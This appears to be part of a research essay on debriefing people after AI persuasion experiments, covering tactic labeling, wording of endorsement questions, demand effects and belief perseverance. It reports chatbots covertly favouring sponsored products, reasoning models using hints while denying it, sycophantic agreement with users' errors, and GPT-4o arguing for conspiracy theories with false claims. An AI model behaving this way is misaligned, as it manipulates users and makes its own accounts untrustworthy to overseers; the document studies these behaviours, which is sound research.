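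AI tactics aren't always this hard to label. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used 11 categories to describe how shopping chatbots promoted sponsored books or talked down the others. Two people labeled 75 book descriptions with an average kappa of .87. Three AI models then labeled the full set of conversations, and a tactic counted as present only if all three found it. On the test descriptions, this procedure agreed with the human consensus at .88.

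Several differences could explain the gap. The categories for the shopping chatbots came from repeated readings of the transcripts, while Smith and colleagues took a list of 17 tactics from *The Hidden Puppet Master*, an earlier study that several of them had worked on. For the shopping chatbots, each item was a short description of one book, and readers had the catalog entry beside it, so they could check whether a chatbot had inflated the book's rating. Advice about money or loneliness can't be checked against a catalog. It therefore seems sensible to build the categories from pilot conversations on the study's own topic, and to leave out of the debrief any tactic that human readers can't agree on.

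Individual claims are easier to check automatically than tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI models to extract and fact-check 466,769 claims. On a sample that professional fact-checkers also assessed, the models' claim counts correlated with the professionals' at .87, and their accuracy ratings at .84. An automatically generated debrief is therefore more reliable when it says that a particular statistic was wrong than when it says that the persuading AI appealed to authority.

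Correctly labeling a tactic also doesn't show that it worked. *The Hidden Puppet Master* ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on 1,035 conversations for which the researchers had measured people's beliefs before and after. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general persuasiveness rating was reliably related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The scores for deception and manipulation barely predicted the size of the change.

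### Asking the model

Using a model's own account of its tactics would take much less work than reading transcripts. Smith and colleagues used a version of this in their experiment, where the agent had to consider the participant's latest message before each reply and commit to at most one tactic from the list. The interface took its labels from that plan. This let the researchers test the effect of disclosure without also testing the accuracy of a detector. They also had no better source of labels, given the poor results with human readers and the classifier.

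In interviews with 12 people who used an early version, nobody rejected a label outright, and several said the labels matched what they had already sensed. This is fairly weak support, because people who have just heard that a chatbot could be manipulative may accept any plausible label for it. Agreement between human readers was also low, so there was no reliable standard for checking the plan. Researchers can get such a plan only from a system they control, since someone studying a company's chatbot from outside usually sees only the replies.

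The model produces a plan before its reply and has it available while writing, so the plan can influence what the participant reads. This is a reason to favor the plan over an explanation that researchers ask for after the conversation, which comes too late to have influenced it.

Still, a plan may leave out what drove the reply. The evidence for this comes from studies of chain-of-thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. A common test is to put a hint in a question and check whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often used hints without mentioning them. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some reasoning models wrote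 "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one.

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that models often give in to a user's mistaken belief even when they have the correct information, then offer plausible reasons for agreeing. A model that can do this could also describe flattery as "building rapport" in its plan for persuading someone.

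Other findings are more encouraging. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites work from 2025 suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This may not help much here, because a capable model probably doesn't need to write out a plan to flatter someone. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but the test used only one type of hint and one set of exam-style questions.

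Researchers also can't assume that a larger model will give a more accurate account of its tactics, because papers disagree about what the evidence shows. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues as showing that larger models are generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites the same study as evidence that reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models.

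It is better to test the plan directly. One of Lanham and colleagues' methods was to insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changed. In a persuasion study, researchers could replace "appeal to authority" with "flattery" in the plan and generate the reply again. If the new reply still relies on experts and contains no compliments, the plan wasn't controlling it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes another approach, which is to change whatever the model said was decisive. Suppose the AI's plan was to compliment a participant because she sounded unsure of herself. The researchers can rewrite her message to sound confident and see whether the compliment disappears. They would need many replies to each version, since a model's replies to the same message vary.

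Even if a plan passes these tests, the researchers should present it to participants themselves and say clearly where it came from. If the chatbot explains its tactics in another conversation, it has another chance to influence the person, and the endorsement rating will partly depend on how well it explained them.

### True statements that leave things out

A debrief can correct an AI's false claims, but it has nothing to correct when the AI used only selective facts. For example, an AI arguing for a flat tax might accurately say that a country's tax returns became shorter after it adopted one, and never mention who ended up paying more. Costello and colleagues instructed the AI to be truthful in one condition of their conspiracy experiments, but that instruction doesn't by itself stop an AI from choosing only the facts that support its case.

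To see that the AI was selective, participants have to compare what it wrote with what it could have written, and someone has to decide which missing facts were important. Two economists with different views on the flat tax would list different facts. A debrief that supplies the missing facts also gives participants an argument against the AI's position. If they then reject the belief, they may be responding to that argument rather than to the discovery that the AI was selective.

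*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests that a chatbot can be powerfully persuasive by presenting some options less favorably than others. In its shopping experiments, nearly every sponsored book got enthusiastic praise, so praise couldn't explain why only some conversations ended in a sponsored choice. The strongest predictors of a sponsored choice were warnings and caveats about the other books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read them. With the other tactics held constant, a chatbot that hedged about all of the ordinary books and none of the sponsored ones was about 21 percentage points more likely to get a sponsored choice than one that treated them alike. The figure for flat descriptions was about 19 points. The models chose when to use these tactics, so the researchers don't claim that the tactics caused the choices. Human readers also agreed least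 about which descriptions were flat (.67), presumably because it is hard to tell whether a dull description is deliberate.

The best way to find omissions is probably to compare the model's output with that of the same model without the goal. One group in these experiments used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but had no instruction to promote them. It described sponsored and ordinary books in almost identical language. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, it wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each ordinary one, a difference that no single description would have revealed.

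Researchers can do something similar for one participant by giving the model the conversation up to a certain point, without the instruction to persuade, and generating several replies. If most of these replies mention a drawback that the participant never heard about, the instruction to persuade is a likely reason the chatbot left it out. The comparison works for only one reply at a time, because the participant's later messages responded to what the persuasive chatbot had written. It also can't reveal a slant from the model's training, which would appear in both sets of replies.

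### A sample debrief

Suppose researchers tell a chatbot to argue as persuasively as possible that a town should close its main street to cars. A participant whose support starts at 40 out of 100 asks how older people would get to the pharmacy. The chatbot answers that this is a more thoughtful question than most people ask. It adds that visits to a nearby town's main street rose by 20% in the year after a similar closure, so the pharmacy would probably gain customers. By the end of the conversation, the participant's support has risen to 65.

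The researchers look up the figure and find that it is correct, but that the same report recorded fewer visits by people over 75. They then put the participant's question to the same model ten times without the instruction to persuade. Eight of the replies mention that some older people would struggle with the walk from the nearest parking lot. Two people read the transcript, and both label the missing drawback as a tactic, but only one labels the compliment as flattery. The debrief could read:

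> We told the AI to argue for closing the street as persuasively as possible, and would have done so whatever the evidence showed. We did not tell it how to persuade you. The AI told you that visits to a nearby town's main street rose by 20% after a closure. This is correct, but the same report found that visits by people over 75 fell. The AI did not mention this, although you had asked about older people. We think it left out drawbacks because of our instruction. When we gave the same AI your question without the instruction, it mentioned a problem for older people in eight out of ten replies. We cannot be certain, because its replies vary and we cannot see how its developer trained it. The AI also called your question more thoughtful than most. One of our two readers thought this was flattery and the other thought it was ordinary politeness. Your support for the closure went from 40 to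 65. We do not know why. It could have been the figure, the compliment, something else in the conversation or your own thinking about the question.

The first two paragraphs contain only what the researchers know: their instruction, the AI's words and the contents of the report. The explanation for the omission is an inference, so the debrief gives the evidence for it and the reasons to doubt it. The researchers don't accuse the AI of hiding the figure for people over 75, because nobody knows whether the model had that figure available. The debrief includes the disagreement about the compliment so that the participant can make up their own mind, but the researchers could leave it out of a shorter version.

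Researchers can't tell whether selective facts changed a particular participant's mind, though they may be most tempted to strengthen the last paragraph to "The AI used selective facts to change your mind." An experiment could show whether omissions increase persuasion on average, for example by requiring the chatbot to mention the main drawback to a randomly chosen half of participants. It couldn't show what moved this participant, who might have reached 65 anyway. Having a model read the transcript doesn't solve this either. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, GPT-4o was given people's starting beliefs and their whole conversations, and its predictions of their final beliefs were still off by about 14 points on average. Participants may not know what moved them either, since most people in the writing-assistant experiments denied an influence that the data showed.

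A debrief this specific takes longer to prepare than most participants will wait, so the researchers may have to do most of the analysis in advance, using pilot conversations. The debrief can then quote the instruction, list any false claims that an automatic check found, and report how often the AI left out each major drawback in the pilot. It should state that those frequencies come from other people's conversations. Participants can compare them with their own transcript before they answer the endorsement question.

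## Wording the endorsement question

Suppose researchers debrief participants and then ask, "Are you happy that the AI changed your mind?" One participant says no because she disliked the AI's flattery, though she still agrees with the view it argued for. Another also still agrees with the view, but says no because he doesn't think the AI changed his mind. The researchers would wrongly record both as rejecting the belief.

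### Repairing a weak item

The item is worded as if the AI changed the participant's mind. Participants who dispute this have no way to say so, and the researchers don't know whether it happened for any particular person, since some ratings would have changed without the AI.

People are bad at answering questions such as "Did the AI change your mind?", which is a reason not to ask one first. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) discusses a 2017 poll in which 29% of Alabama voters said that sexual misconduct allegations against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate, made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock think many of these voters meant that they supported him anyway. They call this response substitution, which means answering a different question from the one asked.

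Graham and Coppock tested the idea with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said the accusation made them less likely to support him, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Graham and Coppock also showed the accusation to a random half of another group. It lowered Republicans' support by 2.01 points on a seven-point scale but made almost no difference to Democrats' support (0.02 points), presumably because they had little support to withdraw.

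A persuasion study has already measured the participant's view before and after the conversation, so it doesn't have to rely on such reports. The item can give the two numbers, such as the 40 and 65 in the street-closure example, without claiming that the AI caused the difference.

The wording should also separate the belief from the method. "Happy" covers both, along with the participant's general mood, so "accept" is a better word. Each also needs its own item because of response substitution, in which people use a question to express an attitude it didn't ask about. Graham and Coppock borrow an example of a diner who liked a restaurant's service but hated the food. If the only question is about the service, the diner may call it terrible. In the same way, a participant who resents the flattery may reject the belief if the only question is about the belief. In Graham and Coppock's experiments,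 letting people first state how much they supported a person or policy reduced the share who reported a change by 10 percentage points. An item about the method might similarly reduce the effect of resentment on answers about the belief. Both items should be on the same screen, in random order. If a study asks about anything else, such as the AI's goal, that needs its own item too.

The question and its response options should both be balanced. "Do you accept or reject the change?" makes both answers look normal, whereas "Do you accept the change?" mentions only one. The scale should have as many options for rejecting as for accepting. If the options are "fully accept", "mostly accept", "partly accept" and "reject", three of the four are forms of acceptance.

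Participants also need an "unsure" option, because some will still be undecided just after learning how the AI persuaded them. Without it, they have to guess or choose the midpoint, where they look the same as people who accept part of the change. But "unsure" also makes it easy to avoid thinking about the question, so researchers should report how many people chose it. If 45 of 100 movers accept the change, 20 reject it, 10 choose the midpoint and 25 are unsure, endorsement is 45% of all movers but 60% of those who gave an opinion.

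Finally, the item has to say whether participants should compare their new view with their earlier view or with the view they would hold now if the conversation had never happened. These can be quite different. Suppose a car hits a cyclist on the main street in the week between the first rating and the conversation, and this alone would have raised a participant's support from 40 to 55. If she rates her support at 65 after the conversation, that is 25 points above her earlier view but only 10 above the view she would hold without the conversation. If the item asks whether she would rather not have had the conversation, her answer will also depend on whether she found it interesting or a waste of time.

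The earlier view is easier to use because the participant can see the number, whereas she has to guess what she would think without the conversation. To elicit that guess, Graham and Coppock recommend the counterfactual format, which asks for people's present attitude and then for the attitude they would have had without the information. This works better than asking about change directly. According to the *Errata* to their article, answers to the direct question pointed in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons, while answers in the counterfactual format did so in 3. But the guesses can still be quite inaccurate. Republicans thought the accusation against Cornish had reduced their support for him by 1.07 points, about half the actual drop. It therefore seems best to use the earlier view in the endorsement item and a control group to estimate what would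 have happened without the conversation.

The repaired items could read:

> Before the conversation, you rated your support for closing the main street to cars at 40 out of 100. After it, you rated your support at 65. Do you now accept or reject this change from your earlier view?
>
> Whatever you think about the street, do you accept or reject the way the AI argued?
>
> (For each: completely accept, mostly accept, accept some and reject some, mostly reject, completely reject, unsure.)

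Starting the question with "Knowing what you now know" suggests to participants that their answer should have changed.

### Which way the biases push

Even with good items, people have reasons to give answers that don't match what they think.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a question proposes, raises endorsement if the statement is "I accept this change" and lowers it if the statement is "I reject this change". Researchers who have to use agree-or-disagree items can give each version to a random half of participants. If 62% of one half agree that they accept the change and 46% of the other half agree that they reject it, endorsement is 62% by the first version and at most 54% by the second. The gap of at least 8 points roughly indicates the effect of the wording.

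Wanting to please the researcher can make participants more or less likely to say they still accept the belief change, depending on what they think the researcher wants. An apology in the debrief for the AI's behavior suggests to participants that they should disapprove. But some may assume that people who built a persuasive chatbot would like to hear that it worked well.

Embarrassment at looking gullible can also raise or lower endorsement, but the repaired item probably makes people more likely to defend the change. A participant who sees that her answer moved from 40 to 65 can't easily deny the change, but she can justify it by saying that the arguments were good.

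Wanting to look consistent mostly raises endorsement, because the participant gave the rating of 65 only a few minutes ago and would contradict herself by rejecting it. But if she has campaigned for years to keep the street open to cars, returning to 40 may seem more consistent.

Resentment at the deception lowers endorsement. It should affect the method item most, but it can also affect the belief item, especially if participants see rejecting the belief as a way to get back at the researchers.

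These biases push answers in different directions, so researchers can't treat the measured rate as a minimum or a maximum. The balance between them probably also changes from study to study. After a mild debrief, consistency may outweigh resentment, and a harsher debrief could reverse that even if people's opinion of the belief were the same.

### Calling it persuasion or manipulation

The debrief comes just before the items, so its wording can affect the answers as much as the wording of the items can. If the AI left out the drawbacks of closing the street, the researchers could tell participants that it "argued for one side", "tried to persuade you" or "manipulated you".

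"Argued for one side" describes what the AI wrote, though people may associate the phrase with lawyers or debating clubs, where arguing for one side is acceptable. "Tried to persuade you" also attributes an aim to the AI but leaves open whether it succeeded. "Manipulated you" implies that it succeeded, which researchers usually can't know about a particular participant. It also implies that the method was objectionable, but the method item is meant to measure whether participants think so. A participant who has just read that the AI manipulated her can hardly answer that she accepts how it argued without contradicting the debrief.

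There is some experimental evidence that the description of an event affects whether people accept it. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) repeated a well-known experiment in which people read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. As in earlier versions, people were more willing to allow the rally if the article emphasized the group's right to free speech. Knowing the researchers' hypothesis did not detectably change this effect, so a loaded description may influence people even when they can tell what it is for. But the article gave readers a reason to allow the rally, so a single word such as "manipulated" might have a smaller effect.

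Experiments with AI give less direct evidence, because the harsher descriptions also contained more facts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's longer card reduced acceptance of the campaign's approach, but it also revealed the instruction to hide the AI's aim. Smith and colleagues' participants were less inclined to follow the agent's advice after a debrief that mentioned manipulation, but no group read the same facts in milder language, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from that word.

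The safest approach is to let participants decide whether the conversation was manipulative. If the AI's instructions contained the word "manipulate", the debrief should quote it, since leaving it out would make the AI look better than it was. Researchers who want to record participants' judgments can ask for them after the endorsement items.

### What research on demand effects has found

Psychologists have worried about demand effects at least since 1962, when Martin Orne argued that participants try to be "good subjects". In his account, they use the recruitment materials, the researchers' behavior and the experiment to work out what the researchers expect, and then act accordingly. Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology* describes how Orne's participants spent hours tearing up paper, a plainly pointless task, because it was part of an experiment.

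Orne also devised a check for this problem and used it in hypnosis research. He included simulators, who only pretended to be hypnotized but had the same clues about what the researchers expected. If they behaved like the hypnotized participants, those clues could explain the behavior of both groups. An endorsement study could similarly give the debrief to people who never talked with the AI and ask them to answer as they think a participant would. If their answers match those of the real participants, the participants' ratings may reflect what the debrief seems to call for. The answers may also match because the simulators guessed well, so this check can raise a suspicion but can't confirm it.

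More recent experiments suggest that participants in online surveys don't do much to help researchers confirm their hypotheses. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, they told respondents that they expected people to prefer news stories from outlets friendly to their own party. In another survey, some respondents read the opposite prediction, with a plausible reason for it. Stating the direction of the expected effect made respondents 10 to 22 percentage points more likely to identify the hypothesis afterwards, but it didn't make the results fit the hypothesis any better.

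Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who take many surveys, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference in samples from Qualtrics, a survey company, where people were also less likely to take in the hypothesis. So some respondents can produce the expected result, but they don't seem to do it unless they are paid.

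In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) created demand in both directions, rather than trying to remove it, and measured how far behavior moved. In experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, they told some people "you will do us a favor" by doing more than they normally would, and others by doing less. The two groups differed by between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation, depending on the task. With a milder wording, which only stated what the researchers expected participants to do, the gaps were much smaller, averaging 0.13 standard deviations in the 2018 version of the paper. According to a World Bank summary, these smaller gaps weren't statistically different from zero in most tasks.

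Later studies mostly agree. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis. This changed what people thought the experiments were about, but not their behavior or the attitudes they expressed. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions and still couldn't eliminate or reverse the known results. In their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to handle it.

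*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* is less reassuring. It combines 252 effects from 52 psychology studies in which researchers varied what participants knew about the hypothesis. On average, answers moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, which is small. But the prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. Demand could therefore inflate a study's result considerably or hide a real effect, and a researcher planning an endorsement study can't tell from the average which will happen.

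### Do these findings hold after a deception?

There are several reasons to doubt that findings from ordinary surveys apply to people who have just learned that researchers deceived them.

In an ordinary survey experiment, participants struggle to guess which answers would help the researchers because each person sees only one version of the material. Mummolo and Peterson found that just 33% could pick the hypothesis from a list without help. After a debrief about a misleading AI, the respectable answer is much easier to guess. Inattention also protected the surveys from demand effects, but a good debrief makes people pay attention.

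Participants may also resent the researchers for deceiving them about the conversation, and this could well make them more likely to do the opposite of what the researchers ask. De Quidt and colleagues classified only about 5% of participants as these "strict defiers", but those participants had not just been deceived about a conversation.

The most important difference is between comparing groups and measuring one group's average, such as finding that 60% of people accept a belief change. As de Quidt and colleagues point out, demand that raises two groups' answers equally cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other, but it still distorts each average. Mummolo and Peterson tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between groups, and Winichakul and colleagues also looked at comparisons. The research therefore gives more support to a claim that people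 endorse one AI's influence more than another's than to a claim that most people endorse either.

De Quidt and colleagues' method can put bounds on the acceptance rate. After the debrief, researchers could tell one random group of movers that they expect people who read this debrief to accept the change, and tell another that they expect people to reject it. Both statements can be true, because each group has read a different prediction that probably has some effect. This matters when participants have already been deceived once. If 69% of the first group and 61% of the second accept the change, the rate without demand should lie between those figures, as long as the study's natural demand is no stronger than these statements.

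To compare two AIs, the researchers subtract the upper bound for one from the lower bound for the other, and vice versa. Suppose the figures above are for an AI that argued honestly, and the bounds for an AI that used flattery are 45% and 54%. The honest AI's advantage is at least 61 − 54 = 7 points and at most 69 − 45 = 24 points. It would still have an advantage even if demand effects had favored it.

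The method assumes that, on average, people don't move against the stated expectation. Researchers can spot a reversal, because the group told that the researchers expect acceptance would have the lower acceptance rate. But if a fifth of participants comply and a fifth defy, the averages barely move, so the bounds are narrow and researchers could miss both effects. The bounds also cover only reactions to what the researchers expect, not embarrassment or the wish to look consistent.

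### A randomized wording test

Researchers can measure how much their wording matters by randomizing it. In the simplest version, they write two debriefs and two endorsement items, then randomly assign each mover one of the four combinations after the second belief rating. The wording can't affect who counts as a mover because movers are identified before they see it.

Both debriefs should contain the same facts. One might say the AI "argued for one side by leaving out drawbacks", and the other that it "manipulated you by leaving out drawbacks". Researchers should use only wordings they would defend as true, so if they think "manipulated" goes too far, they can test "tried to persuade you" instead. For the question itself, they could compare "Do you accept this change?" with "Do you accept or reject this change?", with an "unsure" option in both.

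These invented results show the percentage who accept the belief change, out of 200 movers in each cell:

| Debrief wording | "Do you accept this change?" | "Do you accept or reject this change?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Argued for one side" | 68% | 60% |
| "Manipulated you" | 50% | 46% |

Averaged across each row, acceptance is 64% after the debrief says "argued for one side" and 48% after it says "manipulated you". With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval for that 16-point difference is about 9 to 23 points, so the debrief wording clearly matters. Averaged down each column, acceptance is 59% for the one-sided item and 53% for the balanced one. The interval for that 6-point difference is about −1 to 13, so it could be due to chance.

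The estimated effect of the debrief wording is 18 points with the one-sided item and 14 points with the balanced one. The 4-point difference is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the researchers shouldn't try to explain it. They would need a far larger sample to detect an interaction of this size.

Acceptance ranges from 46% to 68% across the four cells, a spread of 22 points. Reporting that "most people accepted the change" would be wrong, because that is true in only two cells. The researchers should choose the main combination before collecting data, probably the balanced item with the milder debrief, and report its 60% alongside the other three figures. The true rate could lie outside this range, which isn't a confidence interval. For example, if the wish to look consistent raises acceptance by 10 points in every cell, the test won't detect it.

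A comparison between two AIs may depend less on the wording. Suppose the researchers run the same test with an AI that mentioned the drawbacks, and acceptance is 81%, 74%, 65% and 60% in the corresponding cells. That is 13 to 15 points higher than for the first AI, whichever wording they use. They still couldn't say with confidence what share of people accept either AI's influence, but they would have fairly good evidence that more people accept it from the AI that mentioned the drawbacks.

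## Checking whether the debrief informed, failed or argued back

Even a well-worded endorsement question doesn't show why someone gave their answer. Suppose four participants' support for closing a main street to cars rose from 40 to 65, and all four still answer 65 after the debrief. The first has thought about what the AI left out and supports the closure anyway. The second accepts that the AI misled him but is still influenced by the impression it made. The third skipped the debrief, and the fourth read it but thought it was another trick. Only the first participant's answer should count as endorsement.

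A drop in support is just as ambiguous. A participant who returns to 40 may have decided that an AI instructed to argue for the closure was a poor guide, or the facts in the debrief may have changed her mind. If it was the facts, the researchers have measured how persuasive their own debrief was.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

The best-known evidence that debriefs can fail comes from *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). In two experiments, 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, tried an unfamiliar task, which Anderson, Lepper and Ross describe as telling real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly to test social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers told each participant she had done well or badly, then explained that they had chosen this feedback at random before the task began. Participants' views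 of their own ability still leaned towards the false feedback.

In the second experiment, observers who watched someone do the task and overheard the debrief also kept their false impressions of that person. The observers had no pride at stake, so wounded or flattered self-esteem can't fully explain why the impressions lasted.

Psychologists call a debrief that only withdraws the false result, like this one, an outcome debriefing. A process debriefing also includes an explanation of belief perseverance, so that participants know they may still hold an impression that has lost its basis. Greenspan and Loftus, summarizing the 1975 experiments, report that the process debriefing removed the false impressions more effectively. Process debriefing doesn't seem to have become standard, though. Stefanie Miketta, whose dissertation tested debriefs for participants who had received discouraging false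 feedback, writes that most debriefs simply retract the false information.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) attributes perseverance largely to the explanations people build around a claim. Suppose the AI falsely tells a participant that visits to a nearby main street rose after it closed to cars. She might explain the rise by imagining people lingering at café tables once the traffic has gone. When she learns that the claim was false, she still has this explanation, which can sustain her belief that visits rose.

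This makes perseverance hard to tell apart from considered acceptance. The false figure prompted her to think of the café tables, but they may still be a good reason to close the street. She has accepted the change only if she has reconsidered that reason without the figure, and we can't tell from her rating whether she has.

In Siebert and Siebert's own experiment, about 65% of the average change in opinion remained after a retraction. They gave 366 people an invented study suggesting that firefighters who take risks do better at their jobs than cautious ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no relationship, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55. After participants learned that the study was invented, it fell only to 5.10, though the experiment had no comparison group that never saw the study.

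The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of four follow-ups. They analyzed the 251 people whose opinions had moved towards the false study's conclusion and were still at least 0.2 points above their starting point. Those who filled in an unrelated questionnaire ended 1.19 points above their original opinion. A second group read about belief perseverance, with an example, much as in a process debriefing, and ended 0.76 points above it. People who wrote their own arguments for the opposite conclusion ended 0.78 points above it. The last group read three such arguments and ended 0.12 points below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

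In the last group, the three arguments didn't correct anything in the invented study. They were new reasons to think that cautious firefighters do better. Participants may therefore have ended near where they started because two opposing influences roughly canceled out. Someone who looked only at the first and last ratings would conclude that the debrief had restored their original opinion.

Explaining belief perseverance removed about a third of the remaining effect (0.43 of 1.19 points) without any argument about firefighters, which makes it attractive for an endorsement study. But the explanation also told participants that the invented study shouldn't influence their opinion, which comes close to telling them how to answer. A more neutral version could say that people sometimes keep a belief out of habit after the evidence for it is gone, and sometimes because they have other good reasons.

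### Naming what was false

Greenspan and Loftus tested how much detail a debrief needs. In their second experiment, 439 students watched a video of a theft. Some then answered questions that falsely described a woman's gray jacket as red and the stolen wallet as a camera. Afterwards, participants received no debrief, a typical one or an enhanced one. In the typical debrief, the researchers disclosed that they had used misinformation and explained why. In the enhanced version, they also explained how memory errors happen, what they can lead to and that they are normal. They told this group that the camera detail was false but deliberately didn't mention the jacket.

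About eight days later, participants took the memory test again. These are the shares of people who gave the false answer again, out of those who had given it the first time:

| False detail | No debrief | Typical debrief | Enhanced debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen camera (named in the enhanced debrief) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (not named in any debrief) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The general explanation of memory errors did almost nothing to correct the detail it didn't mention. Naming the camera made a clear difference, but nobody received a typical debrief that named it, so we can't rule out that naming it might have worked less well without the explanation. This suggests that a participant in a persuasion study who learns only that "some of the AI's claims were false" will probably keep believing most of the false claims.

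Participants' ratings did not reflect this difference. They rated the typical and enhanced debriefs equally good at explaining what had happened (4.4 out of 5 for both) and reported paying about the same amount of attention to each. A researcher who asked only whether the debrief was clear would have thought both worked equally well.

*How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect* (Blank and Launay, 2014) combined 25 papers in which researchers warned people, just before a memory test, about misinformation they had already encountered. On average, the warnings reduced the effect of the misinformation to 43% of its original size, measured in odds ratios. In three of the papers, researchers also explained why they had planted the misinformation, and Blank and Launay found no significant effect of the misinformation after these explanations. This result is consistent with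 the success of process debriefing, but it comes from only three papers, and the advantage over other warnings was borderline in a more cautious analysis.

In experiments on memory for events, discrediting the source made no detectable difference to how well a warning worked. For example, a warning might discredit an account of a car accident by saying it came from the driver, who had to defend herself in court. This result is a reason for caution about a debrief that says a lot about the AI's motives and little about its claims. However, people may rely more on their view of the source when they decide what to think about a tax or a street closure than when they recall an event.

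*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that studies of public misinformation also find that corrections reduce its effect without eliminating it. The statement says corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. A review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cites a meta-analysis in which more detailed corrections were associated with more persistent misinformation. These findings may be compatible, because researchers may write longer corrections for beliefs that are harder to shift. Greenspan and Loftus ruled out that explanation in their experiment by randomly assigning who received the detailed version, and they found that the detail helped.

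The review also cites a meta-analysis in which corrections of science misinformation, on topics such as climate change, had no significant effect on average. Corrections can therefore do very little when people have held a belief for years. A belief acquired from a chatbot ten minutes ago should be easier to undo, though the participant may have partly held it before the conversation.

There is less evidence on what happens long after a debrief. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) contacted 630 people six months after an experiment that had shown them fabricated political news and then debriefed them, and compared them with 474 new participants. Greenspan and Loftus describe the result as encouraging because the returning participants were less likely to fall for other fake stories. But people who agree to return after six months may be more careful or more interested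 than new recruits. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the debrief from the effect of having been fooled.

False memories of one's own life may be harder to undo. Greenspan and Loftus cite a 2009 experiment in which nearly 40% of elementary school children still strongly endorsed a false memory of choking on candy or being abducted by a UFO after the debrief. The renewed consent in *Unringing the bell* doesn't show that its adult participants had lost their false memory, since someone can agree to the use of their data and still falsely remember being lost in the mall.

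### The conspiracy experiments

The most detailed evidence on undoing a belief that an AI produced comes from the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, which included the chemtrails participant. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued either for or against the theory.

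The first experiment (1,092 people) used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further to remove its safeguards and had allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two changes could be due to chance. People who heard the case for the theory also thought the AI's arguments were stronger and gave them more new information.

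Everyone the AI had tried to persuade of the theory then received a two-step corrective debrief. First, they read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to affirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and the first AI's instructions and was tasked with identifying and rebutting each false claim. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

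Their belief was now 19.2 points lower than before the debrief and 5.8 points below the baseline. The second experiment (814 people) used the ordinary GPT-4o, which turned out to be just as willing to promote conspiracy theories. Belief rose by 11.9 points, fell by 15.4 after the debrief and ended 3.2 points below the baseline. (The changes don't add up exactly because the researchers adjusted the initial rise for people's starting beliefs.)

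This is good evidence that people can give up a belief an AI has just talked them into. In the results with firefighters, by contrast, most of the shift remained after a plain retraction. The corrective conversation is an obvious possible explanation, but the topics and measures differ too.

In the third experiment (818 people), the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, which makes the results important for anyone designing a corrective debrief. Belief rose by only 4.6 points when the AI argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.0 points when it argued against it. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to support the theory, the AI didn't try to, and often argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief. Where it did follow its instructions, its effect was 64% as large as that of the ordinary GPT-4o without the restriction.

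The AI managed this with few false claims. Fact-checking classified 5.9% of its claims for the theories as false, compared with 22.8% in the second experiment. At about 12 checkable claims per conversation, that averages less than one false claim per participant, so a debrief that rebutted only false claims would have contained almost nothing for most of them. The debrief would have to supply the context that the AI left out.

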